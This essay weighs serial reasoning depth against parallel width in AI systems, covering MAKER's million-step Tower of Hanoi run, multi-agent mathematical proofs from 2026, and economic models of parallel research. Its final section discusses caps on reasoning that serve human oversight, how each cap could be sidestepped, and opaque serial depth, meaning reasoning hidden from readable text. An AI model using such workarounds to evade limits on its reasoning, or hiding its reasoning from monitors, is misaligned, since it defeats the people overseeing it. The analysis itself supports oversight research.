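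All of this depends on errors being independent, but a few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason. On one of them, MAKER needed 18 votes to settle on the correct move of disk 2. In some of the wrong answers, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end and placed disk 14 at the top of a peg when it was at the bottom. If a mistake like this were more common than the right answer on even one move, it would probably win the vote and ruin the run.

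Discarding suspicious answers reduced this risk. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones, because a confused model tended to reason in circles. Few answers were that long, so removing them barely changed the average error rate. The main benefit was that fewer moves got wrong answers in both of their first two votes. Answers in the wrong format also tended to come from confused reasoning, so MAKER discarded them instead of trying to repair them.

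### A million calls, about three at a time

Cognizant, whose AI lab developed MAKER, describes it as distributing the task across millions of agents. That is the total for the whole task, and only about three of them need to run at the same time. Each prompt contains the disk positions from the answer that won the previous vote, so the calls for one move can't start until the vote on the previous move is over. MAKER's serial depth is therefore similar to that of one very long chain of thought. With answers averaging about 540 tokens, the chain of dependent steps is over 560 million tokens long.

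The extra width made each move reliable but did not shorten this chain. In their analysis of running time, Meyerson and colleagues likewise conclude that the votes on a single move can run in parallel, so the total time grows in proportion to the number of moves. Giving MAKER a million processors instead of a few would barely make it faster. Similarly, Bernard Fabrot could have passed each remainder in LCS35 to a new computer without finishing any sooner.

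Very short calls let MAKER remove errors before they build up. Fewer, longer calls would still make the same moves in order, and by the paper's formula, voting would soon become extremely expensive. Two answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly. With 1,000 moves per call, many answers would contain an error somewhere, and the whole puzzle would cost about six times as much. With 10,000 moves per call, correct answers would be so rare that it would cost over two billion times as much.

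Because the puzzle's solution is known, an ordinary program can compute the correct input for any move in advance. Meyerson and colleagues used this to measure error rates on thousands of moves without waiting for the earlier ones. They don't make clear whether the full run also used precomputed inputs. If it did, many calls could have run at the same time, but only because a program had already found the positions that the calls were supposed to pass along.

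### Writing out every move at once

The program doesn't have to play through the earlier moves either, because the number of a move is enough to determine the move. For an even number of disks, and with the pegs numbered 0, 1 and 2, the method for move *k* is:

- Write *k* in binary, count the zeros at the end and add one. This gives the disk, *d*. (It is the same rule that found the right switch in the plan with thirty switches.)
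- Divide *k* by 2ᵈ and drop the fraction. This gives *j*, the number of times that disk has already moved.
- If *d* is odd, the disk moves from peg *j* to peg *j* + 1. If *d* is even, it moves from peg 2*j* to peg 2*j* + 2. In both cases, divide the peg number by 3 and keep the remainder.

| Move | In binary | Disk | Earlier moves of that disk | From peg | To peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
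| 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 11110100001001000000 | 7 | 7,812 | 0 | 1 |

MAKER's strategy gives the correct first three moves. Disk 1, the smallest, moves clockwise from peg 0 to peg 1. The only legal move that doesn't use disk 1 is then to take disk 2 from peg 0 to peg 2, since disk 2 can't go on top of disk 1. Disk 1 then moves clockwise again, from peg 1 to peg 2, and lands on disk 2. The strategy also correctly moves disk 2 from peg 2 to peg 1 on move 10,242 (counting from one), the move that took 18 votes.

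As with the thirty switches, many processors could therefore write down the whole solution almost at once. The chain of a million dependent steps comes from the strategy in MAKER's prompt, not from the puzzle itself, so a long task doesn't necessarily require deep serial reasoning.

MAKER's success is strong evidence that many short calls can reliably carry out a long serial procedure. It isn't evidence that parallel work can replace serial depth, because the system kept all of the procedure's depth and the puzzle never needed that depth.

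### Sharing out less orderly reasoning

The Tower of Hanoi is unusually easy to split up because each call needs only the positions of the 20 disks and the last move from the one before it. In a proof or a research project, it is much less obvious what to pass on.

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied this question with people before language models could do such work well. It used the term "factored cognition" for breaking a hard problem into small tasks that different people can do with little knowledge of the whole. In its experiments, participants worked on a problem in short turns and relied on notes from earlier participants. Like agents that work in rounds, such a team can reason for much longer than any one member's turn, although everyone after the first spends part of their turn reading the notes.

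With language models, researchers have since tried several ways of dividing the reasoning. Mahankali, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Divide-and-Conquer CoT*, trained a model to look for parts of its reasoning that could run in parallel. The model begins as a director, thinks for a while and then describes three subtasks. Three copies of it, the workers, each see everything the director has written and do one subtask at the same time. The director then reads their work and either answers or starts another round. The researchers measure the longest path through the response:

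longest path = director's first part + longest worker + director's last part

Suppose the director writes 2,000 tokens, the workers write 3,000, 2,500 and 1,000, and the director finishes with another 1,500. The response contains 10,000 tokens, but the longest path is 6,500.

Mahankali and colleagues started from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and cut the longest path by 35–40% on several mathematics benchmarks, with about the same accuracy. If response time is proportional to the longest path, this makes responses roughly 1.6 times as fast. Some of the saving may have come from shorter reasoning in general, because the training penalised long paths. But when they trained both kinds of model with a heavy length penalty, the one with workers still had a better combination of accuracy and path length than the single-chain models.

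Amdahl's law limits how much more workers could shorten the path. If the total amount of text had stayed the same and the three workers had shared their part of it equally, a 37% cut would mean that 56% of the reasoning ran in parallel. Any number of workers could then cut the path by at most 56%, unless the model also found more to divide.

In Mahankali and colleagues' system, the workers handle different parts of a problem. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) presents Parallel-Distill-Refine, a method in which every call attempts the whole problem and later attempts draw on earlier ones. In each round, the model writes several drafts in parallel and then distils them into a summary of limited length, which may list where the drafts agree, where they contradict each other and what remains to be done. The next round starts from only the problem and this summary,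 and the last round produces a single answer. One possible schedule has eight drafts in the first round, four in the second and one in the third.

Madaan and colleagues compared this method with a single long chain, holding constant the number of tokens on the path to the final answer. The method's accuracy was 11% higher on AIME 2024 and 9% higher on AIME 2025. The comparison is fair in terms of waiting time, but the method uses more computation in total because it also generates drafts off that path. It therefore adds width to a fixed amount of depth. Unlike a majority vote, the summary can keep a useful lemma from a draft whose final answer was wrong.

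A system can also split a single chain of reasoning without running anything in parallel. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) had a small model reason in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the system deletes everything except the question, the first hundred or so tokens of reasoning and roughly the last 4,000 tokens, and the model continues from there. Five chunks allow up to 24,000 tokens of thinking, since each chunk after the first adds only 4,000.

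After the same number of training steps, the chunked model matched or beat one that kept its entire chain of 24,000 tokens in view. It also beat a model limited to a single chain of 8,000 tokens by 5.5%, so the later chunks improved its results. None of its calls was longer than 8,000 tokens, which matters for any limit that applies to each call separately. The chunked model also kept improving when it was allowed to think for much longer than in training, and it solved some AIME problems only after as many as 140,000 tokens.

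Splitting reasoning into chunks saves computation because each new token attends to less earlier text, but it doesn't shorten the chain of dependent steps. For chains that average 96,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training on one H100 GPU would take 7 months with chunks and 27 months without.

### Ideas that do not fit in a short handover

In a trivial sense, any long piece of thinking by a standard language model can be divided like this. The model carries nothing from one token to the next except the text and what it can recompute from the text, so a new call that receives everything written so far can continue exactly as the old one would have. Division is difficult when the handover has to be much shorter than the reasoning behind it.

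Aghajohari and colleagues tested their method on crosswords because they wanted a task on which it would fail. A solver has to remember the words it has already filled in, and a large grid may not fit into the text kept after a deletion. They tested two larger models, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 30B, without any special training. On 7×7 grids, the models did about as well working in chunks as they did keeping the whole chain. On 14×14 grids, they did worse working in chunks but still solved some of the puzzles.

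One reply is that the solver could save its grid to a file and reread it at the start of every chunk. This works for crosswords, because it is clear what the next call will need, but less well when nobody can tell in advance which details will matter. A mathematician may drop an approach after a week and realise a month later that one of its failed calculations contains the key to the problem. A summary written at the end of the week would probably have left that calculation out.

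Another reply is that a procedure can often use a shorter handover if it takes more steps. In the graph task with two targets, a breadth-first search has to pass on a list of every vertex it has visited, which grows with the graph. A random walk, which follows a random edge from each vertex, has to pass on only the current vertex and will eventually reach the right target. If the starting vertex is in a connected piece with 1,000 vertices and 2,000 edges, the walk takes at most about 4 million steps on average, while the search takes a few thousand.

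Madaan and colleagues mention the same theory as a reason for optimism about short summaries, since a randomised procedure can determine connectivity in a graph far too large for its memory. But theorists doubt that notes this short are enough for every problem in P, although nobody has proved that they aren't, or that P and NC differ.

People working in a relay also can't write down everything they know. Someone who has worked on a problem for months has a sense of which approaches are promising but may be unable to explain it. If it takes an hour to understand a problem and each person has ten minutes, the team may never get beyond reading the notes. Language models have less trouble with this because they read much faster than they write, and each new call has the same training as the last, so the notes only have to cover what is specific to the problem.

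It may also be hard to find a good way to split the problem. MAKER received its strategy in every prompt, and Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a plan from having the insight to make one. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into small enough steps, or whether finding the division would sometimes take too much computation. They suggest that any problem may have a useful division somewhere between the whole task and the primitive operations a computer already uses to run a language model.

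That argument is weaker than it looks. The primitive operations inside a model are small steps, but they pass enormous arrays of numbers to each other. Their existence doesn't imply that a page of text would be enough to pass between calls.

Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version of MAKER that divides the task itself. Its agents propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and vote on the proposals, then do the same for ways of combining the results. With enough votes, it multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and pairs of six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy. This is promising, but schools already teach how to break up long multiplication, so a problem that nobody yet knows how to divide would be a much harder test.

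Such problems would also make voting harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, two calls that choose the same move write the same few numbers, so a program can count the votes. Two summaries of the same idea for a proof will almost never match word for word, so another model has to decide whether they agree, and it may miss the one sentence where they differ.

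## Research by many agents at once: the mathematical proofs of 2026

Every MAKER call followed a strategy its designers had written into the prompt. In September 2026 OpenAI gave thousands of agents a problem for which no complete strategy existed, and they solved it in under four days.

The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether the equations allowed a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to speed up without limit in a finite time. They call such a breakdown a singularity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

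OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that singularities can form. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its energy stays finite. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thinner and thinner strand as it speeds up.

### How OpenAI ran the search

The agents used a new internal model, more capable than the public GPT-6 Astra. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups, and agents could send messages to others in the same group. The search went like this:

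1. OpenAI set groups to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others. For Navier–Stokes, it asked some groups to prove that solutions always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.
2. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They proved that such a fluid can form a singularity even with no outside force.
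3. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result.
4. After the groups had explored different approaches for a while, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to consolidate the most useful insights from each group. They put these into new prompts.
5. A group of about 10,000 concurrent agents found the proof, some 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

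Giving different groups different versions of the problem is a good use of parallel agents. A mathematician working alone has to guess whether to look for a proof of smoothness or for a singularity, and may lose years by guessing wrong, whereas enough agents can try both in the time it takes to try one.

The later stages were more serial. No agent could build on the Euler proof until it was finished. The proof took about 50 hours, which left at most 38 of the 88 hours for work that used it. Likewise, the consolidated prompts could not be written until the groups had found something worth passing on.

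The chain of dependent steps also began long before September. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the proof relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 2023 they had combined infinitely many smooth solutions, or "layers", of the Euler equations into one that contains a singularity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, and the Millennium problem required a smooth one. OpenAI's agents had to overcome that last obstacle, which was very hard, but they didn't have to invent the whole approach.

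### How wide and how deep the run was

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. The 10,000 agents averaged 13 million tokens each, or about 41 a second for 88 hours. A single agent writing at that speed would need about a century to produce the same total.

These averages are rough, because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem and upgraded their model partway through. If all 10,000 agents had worked on it for only the last 38 hours, each would have written about 95 tokens a second, and a single agent would need 43 years instead.

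The run was therefore extremely wide, but it was also very deep. A chain of 13 million tokens is over 700 times as long as the chains that Zheng and colleagues' voting system averaged on the AIME contest. Ideas could pass from agent to agent, so the longest chain of dependent steps may have run through many of them. It still couldn't contain many more tokens than one agent could write in the time available. (At a tenth of the speed, an identical run would have taken five weeks.)

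The agents also sent 2.7 million messages, about 270 each, or one every 20 minutes, with some 48,000 tokens of work between messages. If each message had built on a reply to the previous one, the run could have had a few hundred rounds, whereas a majority vote has only one. Because the agents communicated and could reason in sequence for days, the run doesn't show that independent attempts can replace a long chain.

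Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million.

The Euler run was far smaller. A hundred agents worked for 50 hours, a total of 5,000 agent-hours, or about seven months for a single agent. The Navier–Stokes run lasted less than twice as long but had about a hundred times as many agents. Those agents already had the Euler proof when they started the last part of their work, so their result depended on the reasoning in both runs. The difference in size is therefore only weak evidence that the harder problem mainly needed more width.

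### The cycle double cover proof

Earlier in 2026, a much smaller team had settled another famous problem, the cycle double cover conjecture. It concerns networks of points and edges in which removing any single edge leaves the connected parts connected. According to the conjecture, every such network has a collection of closed loops that together use each edge exactly twice. For the edges of a cube, the loops around the six faces work, because each edge lies on exactly two faces. The difficulty is proving it for every such network, including those that can't be drawn on a flat surface without crossings.

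According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the system ran 64 subagents in parallel and took just under an hour. That is at most 64 agent-hours, so one agent could have done the same amount of work in less than three days.

OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* sets out how the system should use those subagents. They were to begin with very different approaches, and the root agent, which coordinated them, was not to tell most of them which approach looked best. The root agent had to keep a register of approaches, grouped by mathematical idea, and move agents away from any that became crowded. The agents could share ideas only after the approaches had developed far enough to reveal their strengths and gaps. Other agents had to attack every proposed proof, looking for errors such as an edge that the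 loops used the wrong number of times.

These instructions fit the evidence from contest problems. Gu and colleagues found that models explore less when they can see earlier answers, so agents that work independently at first should produce a wider range of ideas.

The prompt also told the system to assume that a proof existed and to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* emphasizes the encouragement to persist. The assumption that a proof existed may also have helped, since it kept the agents from spending much of their effort looking for counterexamples. In the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI had to search for both a proof and a counterexample.

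The 64 agents turned three days of thinking into an hour only if all their work was useful and a single agent would have needed all of it. One subagent may have had the key idea early and would have found it without the others. A single agent might also have become stuck on a bad approach and never found it.

### Hundreds of results from single agents

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, produced by the same internal model. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that, according to the company, most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) says almost all of them did, and contrasts this with the 10,000 agents used the month before.

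OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that this is 1 million to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes run used at least 6,500 times as many tokens.

However, the average agent in the Navier–Stokes run wrote 13 million tokens, which is within that range. A typical October result may therefore have taken about as much computation as one of the 10,000 agents used in September. If so, one agent working for long enough could produce a great deal of new mathematics without others working in parallel.

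The problems in the release aren't a fair sample, though. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, of which 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Over 90% of the problems therefore produced nothing that OpenAI released, and some of those might have needed a large team. OpenAI also used its width differently here, trying thousands of separate problems to take on more work in the same time, as Gustafson's physicists did with their larger machines.

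A 199-page paper in the release shows one of the most important results, that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. OpenAI stated that this result didn't come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take that to mean it needed far more than three hours of compute. Even if they are right, the extra compute could have gone into more agents, longer reasoning or both.

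Some of the October results also depend on each other. One concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether any algorithm can decide if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof is 62 pages long and uses two other new results from the release. Four other papers cite the zeta function result. Even if a single agent produced each paper, the reasoning behind some of them depends on several agents' work.

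### What "single agent" means

An agent is usually a model that works in a loop, reasoning, using tools and reading the results. Someone outside the company sees only the prompt and the answer, but the system may sample many attempts in parallel and merge them before it answers. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say whether its single agents did this. Hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking measure the amount of compute, which could go into one long chain of reasoning or many shorter ones.

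The token estimate suggests some parallel work. At 41 tokens a second, the average speed in the Navier–Stokes run, one chain produces about 440,000 tokens in three hours. If the total was between 1 and 20 million, a three-hour session must have run between two and 45 chains at once, or generated tokens much faster. The evidence is weak because the token estimate is a rough guess and the October agents may have run at a different speed.

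The cycle double cover proof also came from a single prompt, given to a system that ran up to 64 agents, so the phrase "one prompt" indicates little about how much work ran in parallel. The phrase "one agent" probably rules out a large team of separate agents exchanging messages, but it doesn't rule out parallel sampling inside the agent. Nobody outside the company can tell from the finished proof how much parallel sampling there was.

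### The missing comparison

To learn whether width replaced depth in any of these cases, someone would have to attempt the same problem with the same model and the same total compute, arranged in narrow and wide forms. Nobody has published such a comparison. For the Navier–Stokes run, the alternatives would look like this, at 41 tokens a second:

| Agents | Running time | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
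| 1 | 100 years | 130 billion |
| 100 | 1 year | 1.3 billion |
| 10,000 | 88 hours | 13 million |
| 880,000 | 1 hour | 148,000 |

If 100 agents had found the proof in a month, most of the work in the real run would have been redundant. If 880,000 agents had found it in an hour, the problem would have needed much less depth than the real run allowed. Each arrangement would need to be tried several times, because a single success may be luck.

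The closest thing to an attempt with fewer agents was by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who worked with several AI models on the same family of problems. In the statement announcing their results, Buckmaster wrote that progress had been slow for most of the past year, but by 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force. A rumour about their work prompted OpenAI to start its run, and its agents settled the unforced case in 50 hours. OpenAI had a newer model as well as more agents, and the two results differ, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of using more agents.

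The published cases also leave out most of the failures. OpenAI used about 170 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, and its September announcement reports only the Euler result from them, although it had moved agents off the others before the end. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive results. Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark has 68 problems and gives each system $300 of compute per problem by default, and Epoch publishes all the code for running it. Researchers could use a fixed budget like that to compare one long attempt with many short ones, at least on problems much easier than Navier–Stokes.

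### Why a second research team may add nothing

Economists also ask how much faster research in general goes with more researchers. A company can at least double its output by building a second identical factory. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling the number of researchers doesn't guarantee twice as much progress. If two teams independently design the same algorithm, the second copy is almost worthless. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine the results.

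Agents can waste a great deal of effort by duplicating each other's work. If 100 agents each choose at random among 100 equally plausible approaches to a problem, they try 63 of them on average. If their shared training draws 90 of the agents to the same five approaches, the team tries only about 15. A coordinator can get all 100 tried by assigning a different approach to each agent, which is roughly the purpose of the register in the cycle double cover prompt.

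Even without duplication, some experiments have to wait for others. Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers work on it, they won't finish in the next ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and usually repeat this several times. A very accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody has to build it first.

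AI research has the same difficulty. Some computations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run much shorter. A company also couldn't skip training by trying every possible model. Trammell calculates that even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, far too many to store, let alone test.

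Coordination sets another limit. A million AI researchers have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and fit their findings together. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever makes this possible, and mentions Anthropic's agent teams as an example. OpenAI's method of consolidating insights with Codex would also count. In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer:

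useful research effort = the smaller of (effort available, effort that current technology can use in parallel)

By this formula, a laboratory whose tools can usefully coordinate 1,000 researchers would get no more done with 100,000 until the tools improved. Amdahl's law sets a similar limit on the speedup of a fixed computation, but here researchers can work on raising the limit by improving the tools.

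### Three cases for automated research

This matters to forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Forecasters usually use history to judge whether this loop would accelerate. If algorithm quality has grown faster than research effort, they infer that more research improves algorithms enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

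Trammell thinks this inference leaves out how quickly parallelization technology improves, and distinguishes three cases:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Effect of automating AI research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research effort | The usual forecast holds |
| Slower than research effort, but faster than technology in general | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
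| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

Trammell believes that a shortage of researchers has been the main limit on technology, and that the tools for coordinating them have kept up. If so, past growth would be a poor guide to what happens when the number of researchers grows far faster than ever before. Even so, if algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown, the loop doesn't explode in Trammell's model either. If they have improved faster, any of the three cases remains possible.

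Trammell's argument is persuasive, but it doesn't establish where the limit is. A few weeks after it was published, 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes, which suggests that a research team can run at that size but doesn't show how many of the agents were useful.

### The parallelization penalty

Many forecasts use a simpler rule, in which *N* times as many workers speed up research as much as making each worker *N*^*λ* times faster. The exponent *λ* lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means a heavier penalty for working in parallel. If *λ* is 0.4, having 50 times as many workers speeds up research only as much as making each worker about 5 times faster (50^0.4 ≈ 5).

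The rule also gives the time that a single agent would have needed to match the Navier–Stokes run, if we accept the rough figure of 10,000 agents for 88 hours:

| Exponent | Speed equivalent to 50 workers | Speed equivalent to 10,000 workers | Time for one agent to match the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 times | 40 times | 5 months |
| 0.6 | 10 times | 251 times | 2.5 years |
| 0.8 | 23 times | 1,585 times | 16 years |
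| 1 | 50 times | 10,000 times | 100 years |

With an exponent of 0.4, one agent could have matched the run while writing only 0.4% as many tokens. The table is useful mainly for showing how little anyone knows, since nothing OpenAI has published makes five months more or less likely than sixteen years.

Chess programmers have measured the penalty for searching in parallel. Running Stockfish on eight threads was worth about 5.5 times as much thinking time, an exponent of 0.82. Deep Blue's 480 chips did the work of about 58 perfectly efficient ones in quiet positions, an exponent of 0.66. The penalty for research could be heavier, because research is harder to divide up than a game tree, or lighter, if a large team tries approaches that a single researcher would never think of.

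A fixed exponent can't be right for very large teams. A power law may describe a tenfold increase in team size quite well and still fail badly for a millionfold one. Suppose 100 engineers would take a year to double the robot factory's productivity. With an exponent of 0.4, about 63 trillion engineers would do it in ten minutes. Trammell rejects the assumption of a fixed exponent, since no number of people could install and test the changes that fast.

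### Slow corporations

Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland proposed a thought experiment in 2025 to help people judge how much automated researchers would speed up AI progress. It compares an ordinary AI company that has a year for its research with a slow one that has a week, a fifth as many researchers and the same total compute. The slow company has far more chips running at any one time, but its staff have hardly any time to learn from one experiment before they plan the next. Most people expect the slow company to achieve much less.

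A hypothetical automated company has researchers that think 50 times as fast as people and are five times as numerous, again with the same total compute. It differs from the ordinary company about as much as the ordinary company differs from the slow one. So anyone who expects the slow company to fall far behind has some reason to expect the automated one to pull far ahead.

One objection is that the comparison may not be symmetrical, because companies today have chosen their staff to suit the chips they have. If they lost most of their researchers' time, they would run badly planned experiments, but if they gained a lot more, the researchers might mostly wait for experiments to finish. Defenders can reply that it would be a strange coincidence if today's companies had exactly as much thinking time as they could use. This seems to me a good reason to expect some benefit, but it doesn't show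 that the benefit is large.

A more important objection for the trade between width and depth is that the thought experiment is largely about speed, and adding researchers isn't a substitute for speed. With an exponent of 0.4, having five times as many researchers, each 50 times as fast, is equivalent to speeding up the original team 95 times. Having 250 times as many researchers at ordinary speed provides the same total labour but is equivalent to only a ninefold speedup.

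### Whether copies of a model work together better than people

An exponent based on human research may understate the gains from running many AI researchers in parallel. New employees need months of training, and a company that hires quickly may have to accept weaker candidates. Copies of a model can start with identical weights and the same context, and can share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell accepts that switching from human to AI researchers could therefore cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together. He also notes that AI models, unlike people, presumably won't leave to found competing companies.

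But even copies can't follow everything that a very large team does. The Navier–Stokes agents sent an average of 8.5 messages a second. If each message had been only 100 tokens long, an agent that read them all would have had to read 270 million tokens, about twenty times as many as it wrote. A person or program therefore has to choose which results to pass on, and may leave out the important one. The choice has to become more selective as the number of agents grows.

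Copies also tend to think alike, which Trammell considers a severe limitation for now. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could make copies more varied by training them differently, and Trammell expects that AI teams should eventually be able to surpass human teams in variety. Identical training makes it easier for agents to understand each other but also makes them more likely to duplicate work, so it could raise or lower the penalty overall.

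Trammell proposes an experiment to find the number of agents beyond which extra ones mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same fixed period to work on the same well-defined task, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, train more efficiently. They would then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much that number changes.

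Progress can slow because extra researchers add less, or because a field has used up its easier ideas. A historian who sees ten times as many researchers produce only twice as much progress can't easily tell which is responsible. Keeping the period fixed helps to separate the two effects, because every population in the experiment starts from the same model with the same ideas still to find.

The experiment would also need some runs with fewer agents and more time, like the matches that compared giving Stockfish more threads with giving it more time. Suppose 100 agents achieve a 10% improvement in a day and a single agent takes ten days to do the same. The 100 agents then provide a tenfold speedup, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5. If a single agent never achieves the improvement because it keeps returning to the same few ideas, no exponent describes the result, and the other agents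 have contributed something that extra time could not.

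## Caps on serial reasoning when parallel compute is unrestricted

If running more agents can achieve everything that allowing more time can, a limit on how long or how fast an AI system reasons won't restrain a developer with enough chips. The limit's effect also depends on which quantity it applies to, and there are at least four possibilities.

### Four quantities a cap could limit

For example, a system might have 100 agents that work in ten rounds. In each round, every agent writes 20,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second, then reads a summary of what the others found.

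| Quantity | Value in this system | How a developer could change it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in one chain | 20,000 | Split each turn into two calls, the second continuing from the first |
| Computation between stretches of readable text | 5,000 operations | Run each token through the layers twice |
| Speed in clock time | 50 tokens a second | Use slower or faster chips |
| Longest dependent chain through the whole system, messages included | 200,000 tokens | Start every round from scratch |

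A cap on the tokens in one chain stops any single call from working through a long argument, which limits what independent attempts can do. In the graph experiments of Mirtaheri and colleagues, voting among chains shorter than about a thousand tokens did little better than chance, however many chains voted. But unlimited parallel compute still allows any number of guesses, and the cap doesn't stop one call from continuing another's work.

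A cap on the computation between stretches of readable text limits how much a model can work out before it has to write something down. The cap allows any amount of reasoning in text and any number of agents.

A speed limit caps how many dependent steps a system can take before a given date. It gives people more time to notice what the system is doing and intervene, but it doesn't change what the system can eventually work out. Processor speeds already impose a rough limit of this kind. Commercial processors reached 3 GHz in 2002 and still run at only a few GHz, so most of the growth in computing power since then has come from doing more in parallel.

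Only a cap on the longest chain through the whole system limits the depth of reasoning. With a limit of 200,000 tokens, the example system would have to stop after ten rounds, and a new run couldn't use anything the old one had found. Unlimited parallel compute would then help only with problems that can be solved by a shallow method or by guessing.

This cap is also the hardest to define. If an engineer reads the final summary and writes a new prompt based on it, the chain of reasoning continues through the engineer. A cap that counts the engineer's step as part of the chain would forbid most ordinary research, but one that ignores it would let a developer reset the count by asking someone to copy and paste. Software can also continue the chain. In a few hundred tokens, a model can write a ten-line program that squares a number 80 trillion times, and an ordinary processor will then carry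 out all the dependent steps. Limits on a model's reasoning therefore matter mainly for work that needs the model's judgement along the way.

### How Google DeepMind measures opaque depth

Researchers have worked out one of these quantities in detail, the computation between stretches of readable text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat everything a model does on a prompt as one large circuit and mark some of its nodes as interpretable, such as the tokens that a person can read. Opaque serial depth is the longest computation between marked nodes. To measure the depth of a network that computes a function *f*, they use a standard definition from complexity theory:

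depth(*f*) = the smallest value, over all circuits that compute *f*, of the longest path through the circuit

The circuit's size can grow only polynomially with the number of parameters in the network, which rules out giant lookup tables. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function to one number.

Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on its depth from the network as written. They trace every path back from each readable output until it meets another readable node, and add up the steps along the longest path. An operation that combines *n* numbers, such as a sum, counts as log₂ *n* steps, rounded up.

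A network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output has a depth of nine steps. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes two steps. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights, adds the results in two rounds and replaces a negative sum with zero, which takes four steps. The output needs one multiplication step and two rounds of addition, which takes three steps.

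Doing this by hand for a real model takes hours, so they also wrote a program that does it in seconds. The program's bounds for the Gemma 3 models are about 28% higher than the ones they found by hand, because it misses some ways of rearranging the arithmetic.

The same program gave a depth of 4,096 for a 91-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. It gave a higher depth, 5,728, for the smallest Gemma, which has one billion parameters. The two designs differ in other ways too, but the comparison shows that a model's size is a poor guide to its depth. A developer can make a model much wider without raising this measure at all.

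Other design choices can raise it enormously:

| Design | What opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Number of layers × (log of text length + log of layer width) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | (Number of layers + text length) × log of layer width |
| Hidden chain of thought, in which the model feeds its internal state back in instead of a token | Number of hidden thoughts × depth of one forward pass |
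| Lasting memory that people can't read | No limit set by the model's size or the length of the text |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' stated aim is high serial depth with low opaque serial depth, so that a system can reason for as long as it needs to in text that people can follow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommends that, all else being equal, developers prefer designs that need a written chain of thought for serial reasoning until they have equally good ways of looking inside models.

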